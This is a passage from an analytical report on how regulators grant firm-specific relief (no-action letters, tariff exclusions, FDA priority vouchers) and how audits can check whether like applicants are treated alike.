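Under its January 2025 policy, the CFPB would not issue a letter on any topic to only one firm. It would invite the applicant's competitors to apply on the same topic and post applications online for 60 days of public comment. Recipients could not advertise their letters, and a letter would lapse automatically if the product changed materially without the agency's approval. Applicants had to show that they addressed an unmet consumer need, so a small variation on an existing product would not qualify.

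These conditions would have dealt with most of the complaints about Upstart's letter, but a start-up would have had to show its idea to larger competitors before it knew whether it could go ahead. If no competitor applied, the start-up apparently could not have received a letter either, which gave competitors a reason to ignore the invitation. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Reboots Policy Statements for No-Action Letters and Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* suggested that worries about first movers might be a pretext for an agency that disliked one-off relief in general.

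The clause on former officials covered only former CFPB attorneys who represented an applicant as outside counsel, so Alder, the hypothetical lender that hired an official from the agency, could have put that person on its own staff and applied as usual. The Consumer Bankers Association objected to the clause, saying that the CFPB should think more highly of its own people.

The CFPB withdrew the policy before anyone could learn whether the conditions worked. It withdrew its sandbox policy the same day, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker*, and does not appear to have replaced either. The agency may still be able to issue letters, because the 2025 policy expressly left it free to grant similar relief outside the policy. The withdrawal therefore removed the safeguards for competitors without clearly ending the relief.

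### PredictIt

PredictIt is an online market where people trade on political events. A share in a candidate pays $1 if the candidate wins, so a price of 56 cents implies roughly a 56% chance of winning. Victoria University of Wellington, in New Zealand, planned it as a research tool. US law generally requires such a market to register with the CFTC as an exchange, but in 2014 the university instead asked for a no-action letter.

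The university promised to run the market as a nonprofit, share its data with researchers, and limit each contract to 5,000 traders investing no more than $850 each. CFTC staff agreed in October 2014. Their letter allowed the second market of its kind in the United States, according to Legal Sports Report's *PredictIt Wins At Court Of Appeals In US Election Betting Case*. The first, the University of Iowa's election market, had also operated under CFTC letters, and the staff considered how the new proposal differed from an earlier market. An earlier letter can therefore help a later applicant even if the agency lets only the recipient rely on it.

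In August 2022 the staff withdrew the letter. They said the university had broken the letter's terms, without saying which ones, and ordered the market to close its remaining contracts by the following February. PredictIt's operators sued with some traders and academics, but the university did not join them. In March 2023, after the appeal had begun, the staff issued a new letter with reasons, including that the university had let a for-profit company, Aristotle, run the market.

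The Fifth Circuit, in *Clarke v. CFTC* (2023), ruled 2–1 that the withdrawal was probably unlawful and ordered an injunction to keep the market open while the case continued. The majority reasoned that the letter was a "license" under the Administrative Procedure Act, which defines the word to include any "form of permission," because the university had sought the letter to get permission for an unregistered market before spending money on it. The majority also found the withdrawal final and reviewable in court, because the CFTC's rules let the recipient rely on the letter and offer no appeal if staff withdraw it. An agency that ends this kind of permission has to explain why, and the CFTC did not explain the first withdrawal. The majority also faulted the later withdrawal because the university had no chance to correct the alleged violations.

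Judge James Ho, who agreed with the result, conceded that the theory conflicted with other appeals courts' rulings and stressed that the ruling was only preliminary. The dissenting judge thought that advice from staff who could not bind the commissioners was neither final nor a license. The CFTC warned that lawsuits over informal letters would discourage agencies from writing them. This worry is reasonable, and Brookings' *How betting platform PredictIt's legal struggle could hamper regulators* noted that the decision could also affect the CFPB, the SEC and the Department of Justice.

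*Clarke* also left recipients of no-action letters with stronger rights than their competitors. In 1989 the Chicago Board of Trade, an exchange, challenged a letter that SEC staff had issued for a competing trading system, and the Seventh Circuit dismissed the challenge. In *Clarke*, the Fifth Circuit accepted that such rulings might still apply when an outsider objects to a letter being issued. An agency in the Fifth Circuit may therefore have to defend withdrawing a letter, but it will seldom have to defend granting one.

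The PredictIt case ended in July 2025 with a final judgment that declared the CFTC's earlier efforts to close the market invalid, according to a PredictIt press release (2025). The CFTC also amended the letter to let a nonprofit research consortium take over the market and hire for-profit companies, including Aristotle, to run it day to day. The staff had cited a similar arrangement as a violation two years earlier. The staff also dropped the limit of 5,000 traders, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Modifies Relief for Academic Prediction Market*.

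PredictIt avoided the cost of registering for more than a decade, but it did not come to dominate its market. The limits on traders and investments kept it small. In October 2025, two newer companies, Kalshi and Polymarket, together handled about $7.4 billion in trades, according to Finance Magnates' *CFTC Spares Polymarket, Gemini, Aristotle and MIAXdx From Swap Reporting Rules*. Bloomberg Government's *PredictIt Gains CFTC Approval to Launch Regulated Exchange* (2025) reports that Aristotle's applications to run a regulated exchange and clearinghouse had been pending since late 2021 and that the CFTC granted them only in September 2025.

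### Letters for other prediction markets and crypto firms

The newer prediction markets registered as exchanges and asked for a smaller favor. US law treats many of their contracts as swaps, a kind of derivative, and exchanges have to report swaps to official data repositories. In 2025 CFTC staff excused several exchanges from these reports, one at a time. Instead, the exchanges had to publish their transaction data and make sure traders put up the full amount they could lose.

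| CFTC staff relief | What the staff agreed not to enforce | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| PredictIt, 2014, amended 2025 | Registration as an exchange | One named nonprofit market |
| Electron and Aristotle, 2025 | Swap reporting | The named firms, if no customer clears trades through an outside firm |
| Polymarket and MIAXdx, as amended December 2025 | Swap reporting | The named firms, without the earlier ban on intermediaries |
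| Phantom, March 2026 | Registration as an introducing broker | Phantom only |
| Crypto perpetual futures, June 2026 | Rules that would hinder removing expiry dates from existing contracts | Registered exchanges with such contracts |
| Passive software, September 2026 | Registration as an introducing broker | Any provider that meets the conditions |

The swap-reporting letters were nearly alike, but they differed on whether an exchange's customers could clear trades through an outside firm. On December 11, 2025, staff gave Aristotle a letter on condition that none of its customers did so. The same day, they removed a similar condition from the letters for Polymarket and MIAXdx, according to Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*. The difference matters commercially because using an outside firm lets an exchange reach customers through their existing brokers.

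Polymarket's condition plausibly differed because the old one no longer fitted its exchange license, which the CFTC had amended on November 24 to allow clearing through intermediaries. Aristotle's license may not have allowed such clearing. The CFTC told reporters that the letters were comparable to those for other "similarly situated" exchanges and clearinghouses. That may well be correct, but it does not explain why Aristotle's condition differed. The CFTC could have explained the difference by adding a sentence to each letter linking the condition to the firm's license.

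Phantom, whose software lets customers hold and trade cryptocurrency while keeping control of their own assets, received a broader favor. On March 17, 2026, the CFTC (2026) announced that Phantom could market software that connects its users to registered brokers and exchanges without registering as an introducing broker, a firm that brings customers to the derivatives markets. Valdez, Yatter and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *What the CFTC's New No-Action Relief Really Means for Self-Custody Crypto Wallets* that the relief was specific to Phantom but showed how the CFTC thought about when such a company must register. Katten's *Technology Service Vendors* went further and described the CFTC's letter as a benefit to the whole digital asset industry.

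Other software companies had good reason to read the letter this way, because it extended earlier interpretative letters they could already rely on. Those earlier letters set out six conditions under which software providers could connect customers to derivatives markets without registering, according to Manatt's *The CFTC Just Drew a Line Between Wallets and Brokers*. But they were written for a more passive kind of software, and only Phantom had the CFTC staff's promise about the new kind.

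Phantom's competitors waited six months for relief. On September 17, 2026, the same CFTC division issued a no-action position for all providers of "passive software," according to PYMNTS's *CFTC Frees Non-Custodial Software Developers From Broker Rules* (2026). Chae (2026), writing for the South Korean news site Wikitree, described it as extending Phantom's exclusive relief to the whole industry. For some crypto futures, the CFTC did not start with a single firm. In June, it let registered exchanges as a group remove the expiry dates from existing contracts, as Markets Media's *CFTC Issues No-Action Letter to DCMs for Perpetuals* (2026) reported.

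### Why some benefits spread and others stay private

If staff publish a letter and explain it in terms that would apply to anyone doing the same thing, as with SEC letters, competitors can follow the reasoning. If the decision rests on one firm's particular facts, especially confidential ones, the benefit is likely to stay with that firm, as with Upstart's letters. Phantom's letter falls in between, because competitors could learn a good deal from it but had no promise of their own until September.

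PredictIt fits less well. Its main conditions were public and simple enough for another university to copy, but only the letter's recipient could rely on it. Opening an unregistered futures market on the strength of someone else's letter would have been reckless, even if the reasoning was clear, because a wrong guess about enforcement could have shut down the business.

The swap-reporting letters depart from the pattern in the other direction. Staff addressed each letter to a named exchange but gave similar letters to several exchanges, so the benefit spread. For a competitor, a good chance of getting the same answer can be nearly as useful as a letter addressed to everyone, although it still has to pay a lawyer and wait.

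Publishing a decision without useful reasons can widen the gap between competitors. Investors could see that the CFPB had chosen Upstart, but other lenders could learn very little about how to qualify.

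## Do political connections affect who gets relief?

In the one large relief program where researchers could check, companies that had given money to the president's party won relief more often than others. Researchers can't check this in most programs because they would need to know which companies the agency refused, and regulators such as the FCA and the FDA generally keep that secret. Even if most recipients had lobbyists, that would mean little unless researchers also knew how many rejected companies had them.

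US tariff exclusions are an exception. Starting in 2018, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), the president's trade agency, posted importers' applications and its decisions online.

### How importers asked for relief

In July 2018 the first Trump administration began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods. By September 2019 the tariffs averaged about 20% and covered almost all of the roughly $550 billion in goods the United States imported from China each year. An importer could ask the USTR to exclude a product. The agency said it was more likely to agree if the tariff would seriously harm American interests, if the product had no substitute from outside China, or if the product was not strategically important to China. It judged strategic importance by "Made in China 2025," a Chinese industrial plan for fields such as robotics and telecommunications.

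An exclusion lasted one year and covered every company that imported the same product, so a successful application could also help the applicant's rivals. But the USTR could define a product narrowly, for example by its dimensions or materials, and a rival importing a slightly different version would still have to pay the tariff.

### What campaign contributions were worth

Fotak, Lee and colleagues collected 52,747 applications for *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (2025) and kept the 7,015 that came from publicly traded companies and had complete data. The USTR approved 1,022 of these, or 14.6%. The average company filed about 19 applications, so the sample covers only about 360 companies.

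The researchers measured a company's connections by its lobbying expenses, its campaign contributions, and whether it hired lobbyists who worked in the Trump administration before or after lobbying for it. The contributions came from company-sponsored political action committees, which raise money mainly from employees and shareholders. All the spending dated from the 2016 election cycle. Share prices fell when the administration announced most of the tariffs, which suggests that few companies had expected them and donated in the hope of an exclusion.

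Companies behind successful applications had given Republicans an average of $3.80 per $1 million of assets, compared with $1.70 for those behind rejected applications. They had given Democrats less, an average of $0.31 compared with $0.57. These sums are small. A company with $10 billion in assets would have given $38,000 at the higher Republican rate.

The researchers then controlled for each company's size, profitability, investment, research spending and industry, as well as the type of product and the USTR's stated criteria. An increase of one standard deviation in Republican contributions, or about $6 per $1 million of assets, raised the chance of approval by 3.9 percentage points. An increase of one standard deviation in Democratic contributions lowered it by 3.4 points, and the same increase in lobbying raised it by 2.2 points. The researchers estimate that without any political spending,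 the USTR would have approved 928 of the applications instead of 1,022. The difference of 94 is a net figure, so the number of changed decisions would have been higher.

A company's shares rose by about 0.5% around an approval, which was worth about $51 million to the median company. The gain was concentrated among companies that had not favored Republicans, presumably because investors already expected the others to be approved.

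The stated criteria also mattered, but one result is puzzling. The main model implies that products in the Made in China 2025 plan were 67 percentage points less likely to win approval, and the researchers explain that the USTR almost never approved them. Yet their summary figures show that these products made up 62% of approved applications and only 35% of rejected ones. The estimates for contributions barely change when the researchers leave out the stated criteria, so the main finding holds despite this problem, though its direction is more reliable than its exact size.

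### Tests of other explanations

Companies don't donate at random, so something else about Republican donors might have helped them. For example, China aimed its retaliation at Republican areas, and the administration might have wanted to protect companies there. The researchers dropped applications from solidly Republican states and got similar results. They also compared companies within the same state, removed the industries that give most to Republicans, and controlled for employment and exposure to political risk. The results for contributions were similar in each test, but the lobbying result lost statistical significance in several.

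The study's appendix, *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (2024), describes a sharper test on 1,836 applications in which different companies asked about the same ten-digit product code and got different answers. Contributions to Democrats still lowered a company's chances, and contributions to Republicans still raised them, though the evidence for the Republican effect was weaker. This comparison is close to the case of Alder and Birch, the two lenders with the same software. But one code can cover several products, and the companies may not have submitted equally good evidence.

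The researchers also studied exemptions from the 2018 steel and aluminum tariffs. The Commerce Department ran that program, invited public objections and worked under an inspector general. It approved about 89% of the 14,671 applications in the sample, and political spending had no statistically significant effect. The researchers take this as a sign that oversight worked, but the evidence is weak. The coefficients for contributions were at least as large as those for Chinese goods, and they were not statistically significant because their margins of error were very large, so this test can't show whether the steel program was fairer.

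Technology importers were well represented in the main sample, where 39% of applications were for products in the Made in China 2025 plan. The results also held when the researchers kept only manufacturers and "business equipment" companies, a category that includes makers of computers and electronics. They did not report results for business equipment companies alone, and the sample excludes privately owned companies, and therefore nearly all start-ups.

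### Exemptions for phones, computers and chips

Fotak, Lee and colleagues write in an article about their study that President Trump tweeted about personally granting or withholding exclusions, including after a dinner with Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook. In Trump's second term, relief for electronics importers has depended even less on a formal application process.

In April 2025 the administration exempted smartphones, computers and chips from its new "reciprocal" tariffs by publishing a list of product codes. This was formally a class exemption. Importers had not filed public applications, so nobody can compare the products that got relief with those that did not. Apple clearly benefited, but that alone does not show that officials designed the exemption for it.

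That August, Trump announced that Apple would be exempt from a coming tariff on semiconductors (Mendes, 2025, *Apple’s $100B US commitment got it a 100% chip tariff exemption*). Apple had just promised to invest another $100 billion in the United States. Reports suggest that Apple avoided the tariff partly by also agreeing to have Intel, a chipmaker with US government backing, manufacture some of its chips (Hess, 2026, *Trump admin reportedly urged Apple to procure chips from Intel*).

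The chip tariff that took effect in January 2026 was much narrower than the one Trump had threatened. It put a 25% duty on certain advanced chips and exempted imports for use in US data centers. As a result, $143.2 billion worth of computer equipment entered the country in the first half of 2026 largely without paying the duty, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). The exemption depends on how the buyer uses the equipment, not on who the buyer is, though the companies building the most data centers gain the most. A review that could end the exemption was due on July 1, but the government had still not published it in late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026).

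Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops* reports that the administration has since planned a broader tariff that could also cover servers, laptops and game consoles. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States would be exempt. This condition fits a tariff meant to bring factories to the country, so exempting a company that builds one isn't favoritism in itself. It would become favoritism if officials accepted a vague promise from one company and demanded a finished factory from another. Unlike a deal with the president, a published formula, such as a set amount of tariff-free imports for each dollar invested, would let a smaller importer work out what it had to do.

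### The FDA's priority vouchers

The FDA's Commissioner's National Priority Voucher program has raised similar complaints about the drug industry. Commissioner Marty Makary launched it in June 2025 to cut the review of selected drugs from 10–12 months to one or two. According to McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, a drug had to serve at least one of five priorities: responding to a public health crisis, delivering an innovative treatment, meeting a large unmet medical need, moving production to the United States, or making drugs more affordable. Almost any promising drug could meet one, so the selections depended heavily on who made them.

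FDA Law Blog's *And We’re Off* reported that a council of FDA officials would select no more than five participants in the first year. The FDA would contact a company only to request more information or award it a voucher, so a rejected company got no reasons and might not even know it had been rejected. In October 2025 the agency named nine recipients instead of five, according to Mondaq's *Inaugural Class of Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Recipients Announced*. The total eventually reached 22 drugs.

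The FDA openly linked vouchers to prices. Its October announcement, reprinted in Right Now Oregon's *FDA Awards Nine Fast Track Vouchers for Drugs Addressing Major National Priorities* (2025), mentioned affordability under "Most Favored Nation pricing," the president's policy of tying US drug prices to the lower prices in other rich countries. When the FDA (2025) announced six more vouchers on November 6, Makary said some recipients had "agreed to increase affordability." Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk received vouchers for weight-loss drugs in that round and reached pricing agreements with the White House the same day.

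Critics asked whether the FDA's priority voucher program favored companies that had met the president's demands. Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman, called the program "shrouded in secrecy" and said the FDA had not answered several inquiries from Congress, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*. Drug industry groups also asked the FDA to be more open about the program, according to RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program*.

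The FDA responds in its *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* that its scientists make independent recommendations and the usual part of the agency makes the final decision on approval. This addresses the worry that a bad drug might get through, but it does not explain why one company got a voucher and its competitor did not. The voucher itself was valuable because it brought approval forward by eight months or more for several drugs.

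Affordability was a published criterion, so a company that cut its prices qualified under the program's own terms. It is less clear that the FDA should use that criterion. Barron and Rakoff would let an agency ask only for things relevant to its statute, and the FDA's job is to judge whether drugs are safe and effective. The arrangement also closely resembles the bargaining that Epstein warned about. The program suits large companies best, because a start-up with nothing on the market has no prices to cut.

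No company has received a new voucher since Makary left the FDA in May 2026. That November, Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the program, and one source said FDA leaders had told companies it was not moving forward. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, replied that the pilot was ongoing and that the FDA was reviewing comments from a June public hearing. McGovern reports that the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs by then and that career scientists were again setting the review schedule for the nine still in the program.

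### Three explanations for the same pattern

If politically connected companies get more relief, officials may be rewarding their supporters. But a company that can afford lobbyists can also afford good lawyers and economists, so its applications may be better. Its contacts may also tell it early what officials want to see. Publishing those criteria would remove only this last advantage.

An earlier paper, *Protection for Free?* (Ludema, Mayda and Mishra, 2013), studied tariff suspensions that Congress considered from 1999 to 2006. It modeled lobbying as a way for companies to give legislators information, a more innocent explanation than favoritism.

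Fotak and colleagues argue that information can't explain their results, because donating to Democrats lowered a company's chances. This is their best argument, since a company that donates to Democrats probably has capable lawyers too, and its contacts should at worst have made no difference. But about three-quarters of the applications from donors came from companies that had given to both parties, which makes it hard to separate the effects of giving to each. When the researchers controlled for the stated criteria but left out Republican contributions, the penalty for donating to Democrats was no longer statistically significant, possibly because the same companies' Republican contributions were hiding it.

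The study's other results are mixed. Companies whose directors had worked in government did no better, which suggests that inside knowledge wasn't enough. Companies that gave to Trump's inauguration did no better either, which is odd if officials were rewarding loyalty. Companies that hired lobbyists with ties to the administration did better, but those lobbyists could have helped by asking for favors, writing stronger applications or knowing what the USTR wanted. Rewards and punishments probably explain part of the pattern, but the study can't show how much.

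Better evidence could separate the explanations:

| Test | Officials reward supporters | Connected companies apply better | Connected companies know sooner what to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts score old applications without seeing names | Connected companies still win more often at equal scores | The advantage disappears at equal scores | The advantage mostly disappears at equal scores |
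| The agency publishes detailed reasons | The advantage remains | The advantage mostly remains | The advantage shrinks in later rounds |
| The other party wins the White House | The advantage switches to its donors | The advantage remains | The advantage moves to companies with contacts in the new administration |

Researchers could try the first test now because the tariff applications are public. A change of party would be a less conclusive test, because donors to the winning party often have contacts in that party too. It has also produced little data so far, since the Biden administration did not accept new applications until October 2024 and had decided few if any of them when Fotak and colleagues wrote their article.

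The agency's internal records would be the most direct evidence. If staff recommended refusing a donor's application and a political appointee overruled them without giving a reason related to the criteria, better lawyers would not plausibly explain the approval. For the voucher program, the FDA would first have to disclose which companies asked for a voucher and never heard back.

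## How can anyone check that like applications are decided alike?

In a consistency audit, someone other than the decision-maker checks whether like applications got like decisions. The auditor needs every application, including those the agency refused. If an agency publishes only its approvals, the public can read Alder's letter but may never learn that Birch asked for one.

The auditor also needs the criteria in force on the date of each decision. An agency that refused one company in March and approved a similar one in October may have been right both times if its rules changed in June. This record is easy to lose. The Commerce Department made many changes in 2020 to how it decided requests for relief from steel and aluminum tariffs, but its public guidance still dated from June 2019, according to *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2021) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which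 audits federal agencies for Congress.

The agency must also have recorded its reasons, and the auditor needs a way to match similar applications. For lending software, matched applicants might offer the same type of loan and have similar evidence on whether their software discriminates, regardless of which law firms they hired. The auditor should choose these characteristics before looking at the decisions, because someone who knows the outcomes can make almost any two applications look alike or different.

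### Reading the files

The most direct method is to sample case files and check each decision against the criteria and the evidence. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (2021) did this for exclusions from the steel and aluminum tariffs. An exclusion let a company import a product without paying the tariff if American producers could not supply enough of it at satisfactory quality. Producers could object by claiming that they were able to supply it. Commerce's International Trade Administration (ITA) weighed the evidence and recommended a decision, which a second Commerce bureau usually followed.

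By the end of June 2019, Commerce had approved 82% of the requests that nobody opposed but only 16% of the 9,282 that drew objections. The auditors examined 115 of the contested requests: 100 chosen at random and another 15 in which ITA had consulted a technical expert.

In 47 of the 115 cases, ITA had recommended refusal even though the objecting producer had omitted required information or given it incompletely. In 37, the producer's own statements conflicted on whether it could make the product within the required eight weeks. One company said it paid more than $40 million in tariffs on tinplate, the coated steel used in food cans, after Commerce refused its requests. The company had still been testing whether the objector's product was good enough.

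In 67 of the 115 cases, ITA had not recorded how it reached its conclusion about American supply, which is the most important finding for consistency. In one of the other problem cases, two experts advised approving a request for seamless pipe because the objector's welded pipe was not a suitable substitute. ITA recommended refusal anyway, and its officials could not explain why. In another, ITA recommended approval because it had overlooked two objections. Senior officials could also change a recommendation without saying so.

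The auditors tested each decision separately instead of comparing similar requests, and they found no fraud, so their findings don't prove that Commerce treated like companies differently. But they often could not have compared two decisions properly, because nobody had written down the reasons for either. Fotak and colleagues suggested that oversight had kept politics out of this program, and the gaps in its records make that harder to accept.

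ITA and its sister bureau complained that the sample was small and dated, and that the auditors had picked 15 cases by hand. The handpicked cases had little effect on the finding, since reasons were also missing in 64 of the 100 random cases. The auditors declined to extend their results to all 9,282 requests because the cases varied so much. Some predated September 2018, when Commerce first let applicants rebut objections.

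Commerce accepted most of the recommendations. ITA drew up a new form with space for its reasons and planned to attach the completed form to each published decision. A December 2020 rule also clarified the eight-week test. A producer now had to be able to deliver within eight weeks or, if not, sooner than the applicant's foreign supplier could.

ITA refused to let its experts seek missing information from companies. It argued that an expert who called some companies and not others would make the process less fair. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General replied that ITA could set up a standard procedure for such questions. That seems right, because without one a company can lose for leaving out a fact that nobody asked for.

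Even with better forms, file review is limited because a file contains only what officials put in it. *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (2019), an alert from the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, reported that officials had discussed pending requests with interested companies off the record. The department's later actions were sometimes consistent with those conversations. A month after the alert, Commerce told staff at the bureau that made the final decisions to document and publish all such contacts. The auditors did not test whether staff complied.

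### The China tariff files

GAO's *U.S.-China Trade* (2021) covers the same tariff exclusions for Chinese goods that Fotak and colleagues studied. It reports that USTR received about 53,000 requests and refused 87% of them. GAO read 16 case files in detail, 12 on new exclusions and four on extending old ones.

To keep decisions consistent when a company filed several requests, a USTR reviewer was supposed to compare the recommendations before they went to the agency's general counsel. USTR's training materials did not describe this check, and staff applied it unevenly. Of the 11 files that required it, two showed that it took place after the general counsel had already made a recommendation, and two did not show when it took place. In another file, the general counsel reversed a recommendation to refuse and left the comment box empty. USTR told refused applicants the main reason for its decision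 but gave no reasons for approvals, so a refused company could not learn what a successful rival had done better.

The Trade Representative had the final say, but this review was also a weak check. One memorandum recommended refusing 4,416 requests at once, and officials said the review never changed a recommendation.

Sixteen files can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. If one file in 20 had a particular fault, a random sample of 12 would miss it more than half the time. GAO therefore did not generalize from its sample. It recommended that USTR write down its full procedures for exclusions and extensions, and GAO reports that USTR did so in February 2022. By then USTR had already decided the 53,000 requests, so the new procedures could only help later applicants.

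### Comparing approval rates

A statistical analysis can cover every application instead of a sample. GAO collected the requests and decisions from USTR's websites and found that USTR had approved requests under its first two tariff lists about 27 percentage points more often than requests under the later two. The lists covered different goods, but a gap of 21 points remained after GAO controlled for product type, China's share of imports and several other characteristics.

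USTR explained that for the later lists it had asked companies for their total revenue, which let reviewers judge whether a tariff would cause "severe economic harm." If so, some early applicants may have won exclusions that USTR would have refused a year later. USTR also objected that the analysis did not properly account for all of its criteria. An agency with vague criteria can raise that objection to any statistical comparison, and GAO answered that USTR had never defined severe economic harm or supplied measures for many of the other criteria.

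An audit's result can depend heavily on what the auditor controls for. Suppose 400 companies apply for relief, and 100 of them have political connections. The agency approves 60 of the connected companies (60%) and 120 of the other 300 (40%), a gap of 20 percentage points. The auditor then sorts the applications by the quality of their evidence.

| | Connected companies approved | Other companies approved |
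|---|---|---|
| All files | 60 of 100 (60%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| Strong files | 56 of 80 (70%) | 84 of 120 (70%) |
| Weak files | 4 of 20 (20%) | 36 of 180 (20%) |

The gap vanishes. Connected companies did better only because 80% of them had strong files, compared with 40% of the others.

This would clear the agency of treating similar files differently, but similar companies may still have fared differently. If a file is strong because the company's product is safer, the agency should reward it. But if it is strong only because the company had better lawyers, as Alder did, money still affects who gets relief, and an auditor who controls for file quality will miss that effect.

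Letting applicants fix weak files and reapply would help show which explanation is right. Suppose half of the weak files in each group become strong, and the approval rates for strong and weak files stay the same. The agency would then approve 65 of the 100 connected companies and 165 of the other 300, cutting the gap in approval rates from 20 percentage points to 10. Companies that could fix their files this easily probably had adequate products from the start.

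The result also depends on who rates the files. Suppose the agency's own staff rated them, knowing the applicants' names, and marked 40 weak files from connected companies as strong. The table would look the same, but connected companies would actually have submitted 60 weak files and won approval for 32 of them, or 53%, compared with 20% for everyone else. The raters should therefore be outsiders who see neither the names nor the decisions.

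### Giving two reviewers the same file

An agency can avoid having to match similar applications by giving the same file to two reviewers who work separately. If they disagree, the difference must come from the reviewers. This test measures how much a decision depends on who happens to read the application, which could be a lot even in an honest agency. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, found that high turnover among reviewers of steel and aluminum requests added to errors and delays.

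USTR had two reviewers read each request, but the second saw the first's recommendation, so their agreement is weak evidence of consistency. A second reading has to be blind to be useful. USTR's reviewers spent no more than about 15 minutes on a request, so blind second readings of 400 requests would have taken only about 100 hours.

Agreement rates between reviewers can mislead when an agency refuses nearly every request. USTR refused 95% of requests under its later tariff lists. Two reviewers who each refused 95% of files at random would agree about 90% of the time, so 92% agreement would be a poor result. The auditor should look mainly at the files that at least one reviewer would approve.

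Two reviewers can also agree because they share a bias. If both think a famous company deserves the benefit of the doubt, they will both approve its request. The agency can test for this by removing the company's name from one copy of the request, although a detailed description of a product often reveals its maker.

### Waiting for someone to complain

Courts and complainants can examine a single case much more closely than an auditor with thousands of files can. In one case, the FCC excused a company that filed a complaint late, after sending one check instead of two and underpaying its fee by $5. The D.C. Circuit threw out the waiver because the FCC had not identified any special circumstances. The court warned that without that requirement, an agency could excuse the complainants it "likes."

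But almost nobody challenges waivers and exemptions in court, according to Nielson's *How Agencies Choose Whether to Enforce the Law* (2018), which surveyed nine US agencies and interviewed officials at four. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) receives hundreds of exemption requests in an ordinary year, but its officials could remember only one lawsuit, which ended without a formal ruling.

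The lack of lawsuits is weak evidence that agencies are consistent, since competitors often have other reasons not to sue. The cases that reach court are also unrepresentative, because they tend to involve companies that can afford to sue. Even a company that sues can usually compare its treatment only with decisions it has heard about. When the FCC gave some phone companies more time to make their handsets work with hearing aids and refused others, the refused companies sued and lost. The FCC had explained that those companies had not tried hard enough to comply.

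Complainants are still useful to auditors because they know what happened after the decision. In the steel case, the inspector general surveyed companies that Commerce had refused. One said that the American producer whose objection had defeated its application later ignored its requests for a price. The auditors did not verify the survey answers, but nothing in Commerce's files would have led them to ask what happened after a refusal.

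### What agencies are asked to do

ACUS, the federal advisory body, addressed these problems in Recommendation 2017-7, on regulatory waivers and exemptions, which agencies are not required to follow. ACUS asks them to consider setting standards and procedures for granting relief, and encourages them to seek public comment both when they write those standards and when they decide on individual waivers.

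Nielson, then a law professor at Brigham Young University, wrote the supporting report, and much of his article comes from it. He thinks relief should be rare, and that the risk of abuse is greatest when an agency grants relief that nobody formally requested, under vague standards and without public comment. In *The Policing of Prosecutors*, he also applies the ACUS recommendations to criminal law, where he wants prosecutors to document why they decline to charge someone.

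His survey shows how much practices varied among the agencies that chose to answer when ACUS made its recommendation. It can't show whether agencies improved afterward.

| Agency and type of relief | Requests a year | Share granted | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA exemptions, excluding drones | 400–500 | About 75% | Requests and answers on a public docket |
| Mine safety modifications | About 50 | About 36%, with many others withdrawn | All petitions and all outcomes |
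| Truck and bus safety exemptions | About 1,100 | Just under 60% | The agency tried to publish its decisions |
| Alcohol and tobacco tax waivers | Fewer than 25 | About 85% | Essentially nothing, because of tax confidentiality |

The Mine Safety and Health Administration came closest to providing what an auditor needs. It published every petition and every outcome, including refusals. It also sent investigators to the mine to establish the facts but not to make a recommendation, which kept the evidence separate from the decision. Agencies were much less open about violations they chose not to pursue, and four of the nine agencies surveyed did not answer that part of the survey.

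Some agencies doubted that precise standards would help. The Labor Department's pension office told Nielson that its decisions may depend on "one small detail," so rigid criteria could produce wrong answers. The truck safety agency said it could not foresee every situation that might justify relief. Both points are fair, and both are grounds for agencies to explain their decisions better. If one detail decides a case, the agency can name it, and the next applicant or auditor can check whether other cases had it too.

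### Trade secrets and reluctant applicants

Companies object that publishing applications would expose their trade secrets and discourage them from applying. Some evidence supports the second point. When Nielson interviewed CFPB officials, the agency had issued only Upstart's no-action letter, and nobody had used a separate program for testing new consumer disclosures. The officials suggested that companies might not want the scrutiny of a public process, but they weren't sure, and thought companies might also not want to pay the cost of going first.

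Other agencies have published applications and still received many. The FAA received more than 16,000 drone requests in about a year, and importers filed tens of thousands of tariff requests on public websites. These applicants had more to gain than a lender that only wants reassurance about a law. An operator that cannot legally fly without permission will accept publicity, but the lender may decide not to apply. Publicity therefore probably deters some applicants, mainly where the relief is worth little or the product is still secret.

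Secrecy also harms other companies. In 66 of the 115 steel and aluminum cases, the objecting producer said it had relevant confidential information but gave no public summary. Commerce refused all 66 requests. The applicants had to answer evidence they could not see, even though Commerce's rules required them to summarize their own confidential evidence when they replied. The inspector general recommended that objectors also provide summaries, and Commerce generally agreed. An objector could say, for example, that its factory has enough spare capacity to fill the order, but withhold its customers' names and its costs.

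An agency can be audited without publishing trade secrets. The inspector general's staff read the confidential submissions and reported their findings without revealing the submissions, and FDA researchers similarly studied refused breakthrough requests without naming the drugs. An auditor with the same access could check the alcohol and tobacco tax waivers that the public cannot see, or reviews of frontier AI models that are secret for security reasons. Outsiders would have to trust the auditor, so it matters that the auditor does not answer to the officials who made the decisions.

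## Can relief be extended to competitors without losing its purpose?

An audit may show that an agency treated Birch worse than Alder, but by then Alder could already have the customers. An agency can avoid some of this harm by designing relief that also benefits Birch. But agencies often use relief to reward a firm for going first and to watch it closely, and both become harder as more firms receive it.

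### What each safeguard does for a rival

Knight and Mitchell proposed several safeguards in the published version of their paper on the sandbox paradox. Knight (2022) presented these safeguards to state legislators in *Maryland Should Consider Creating a Regulatory Sandbox*.

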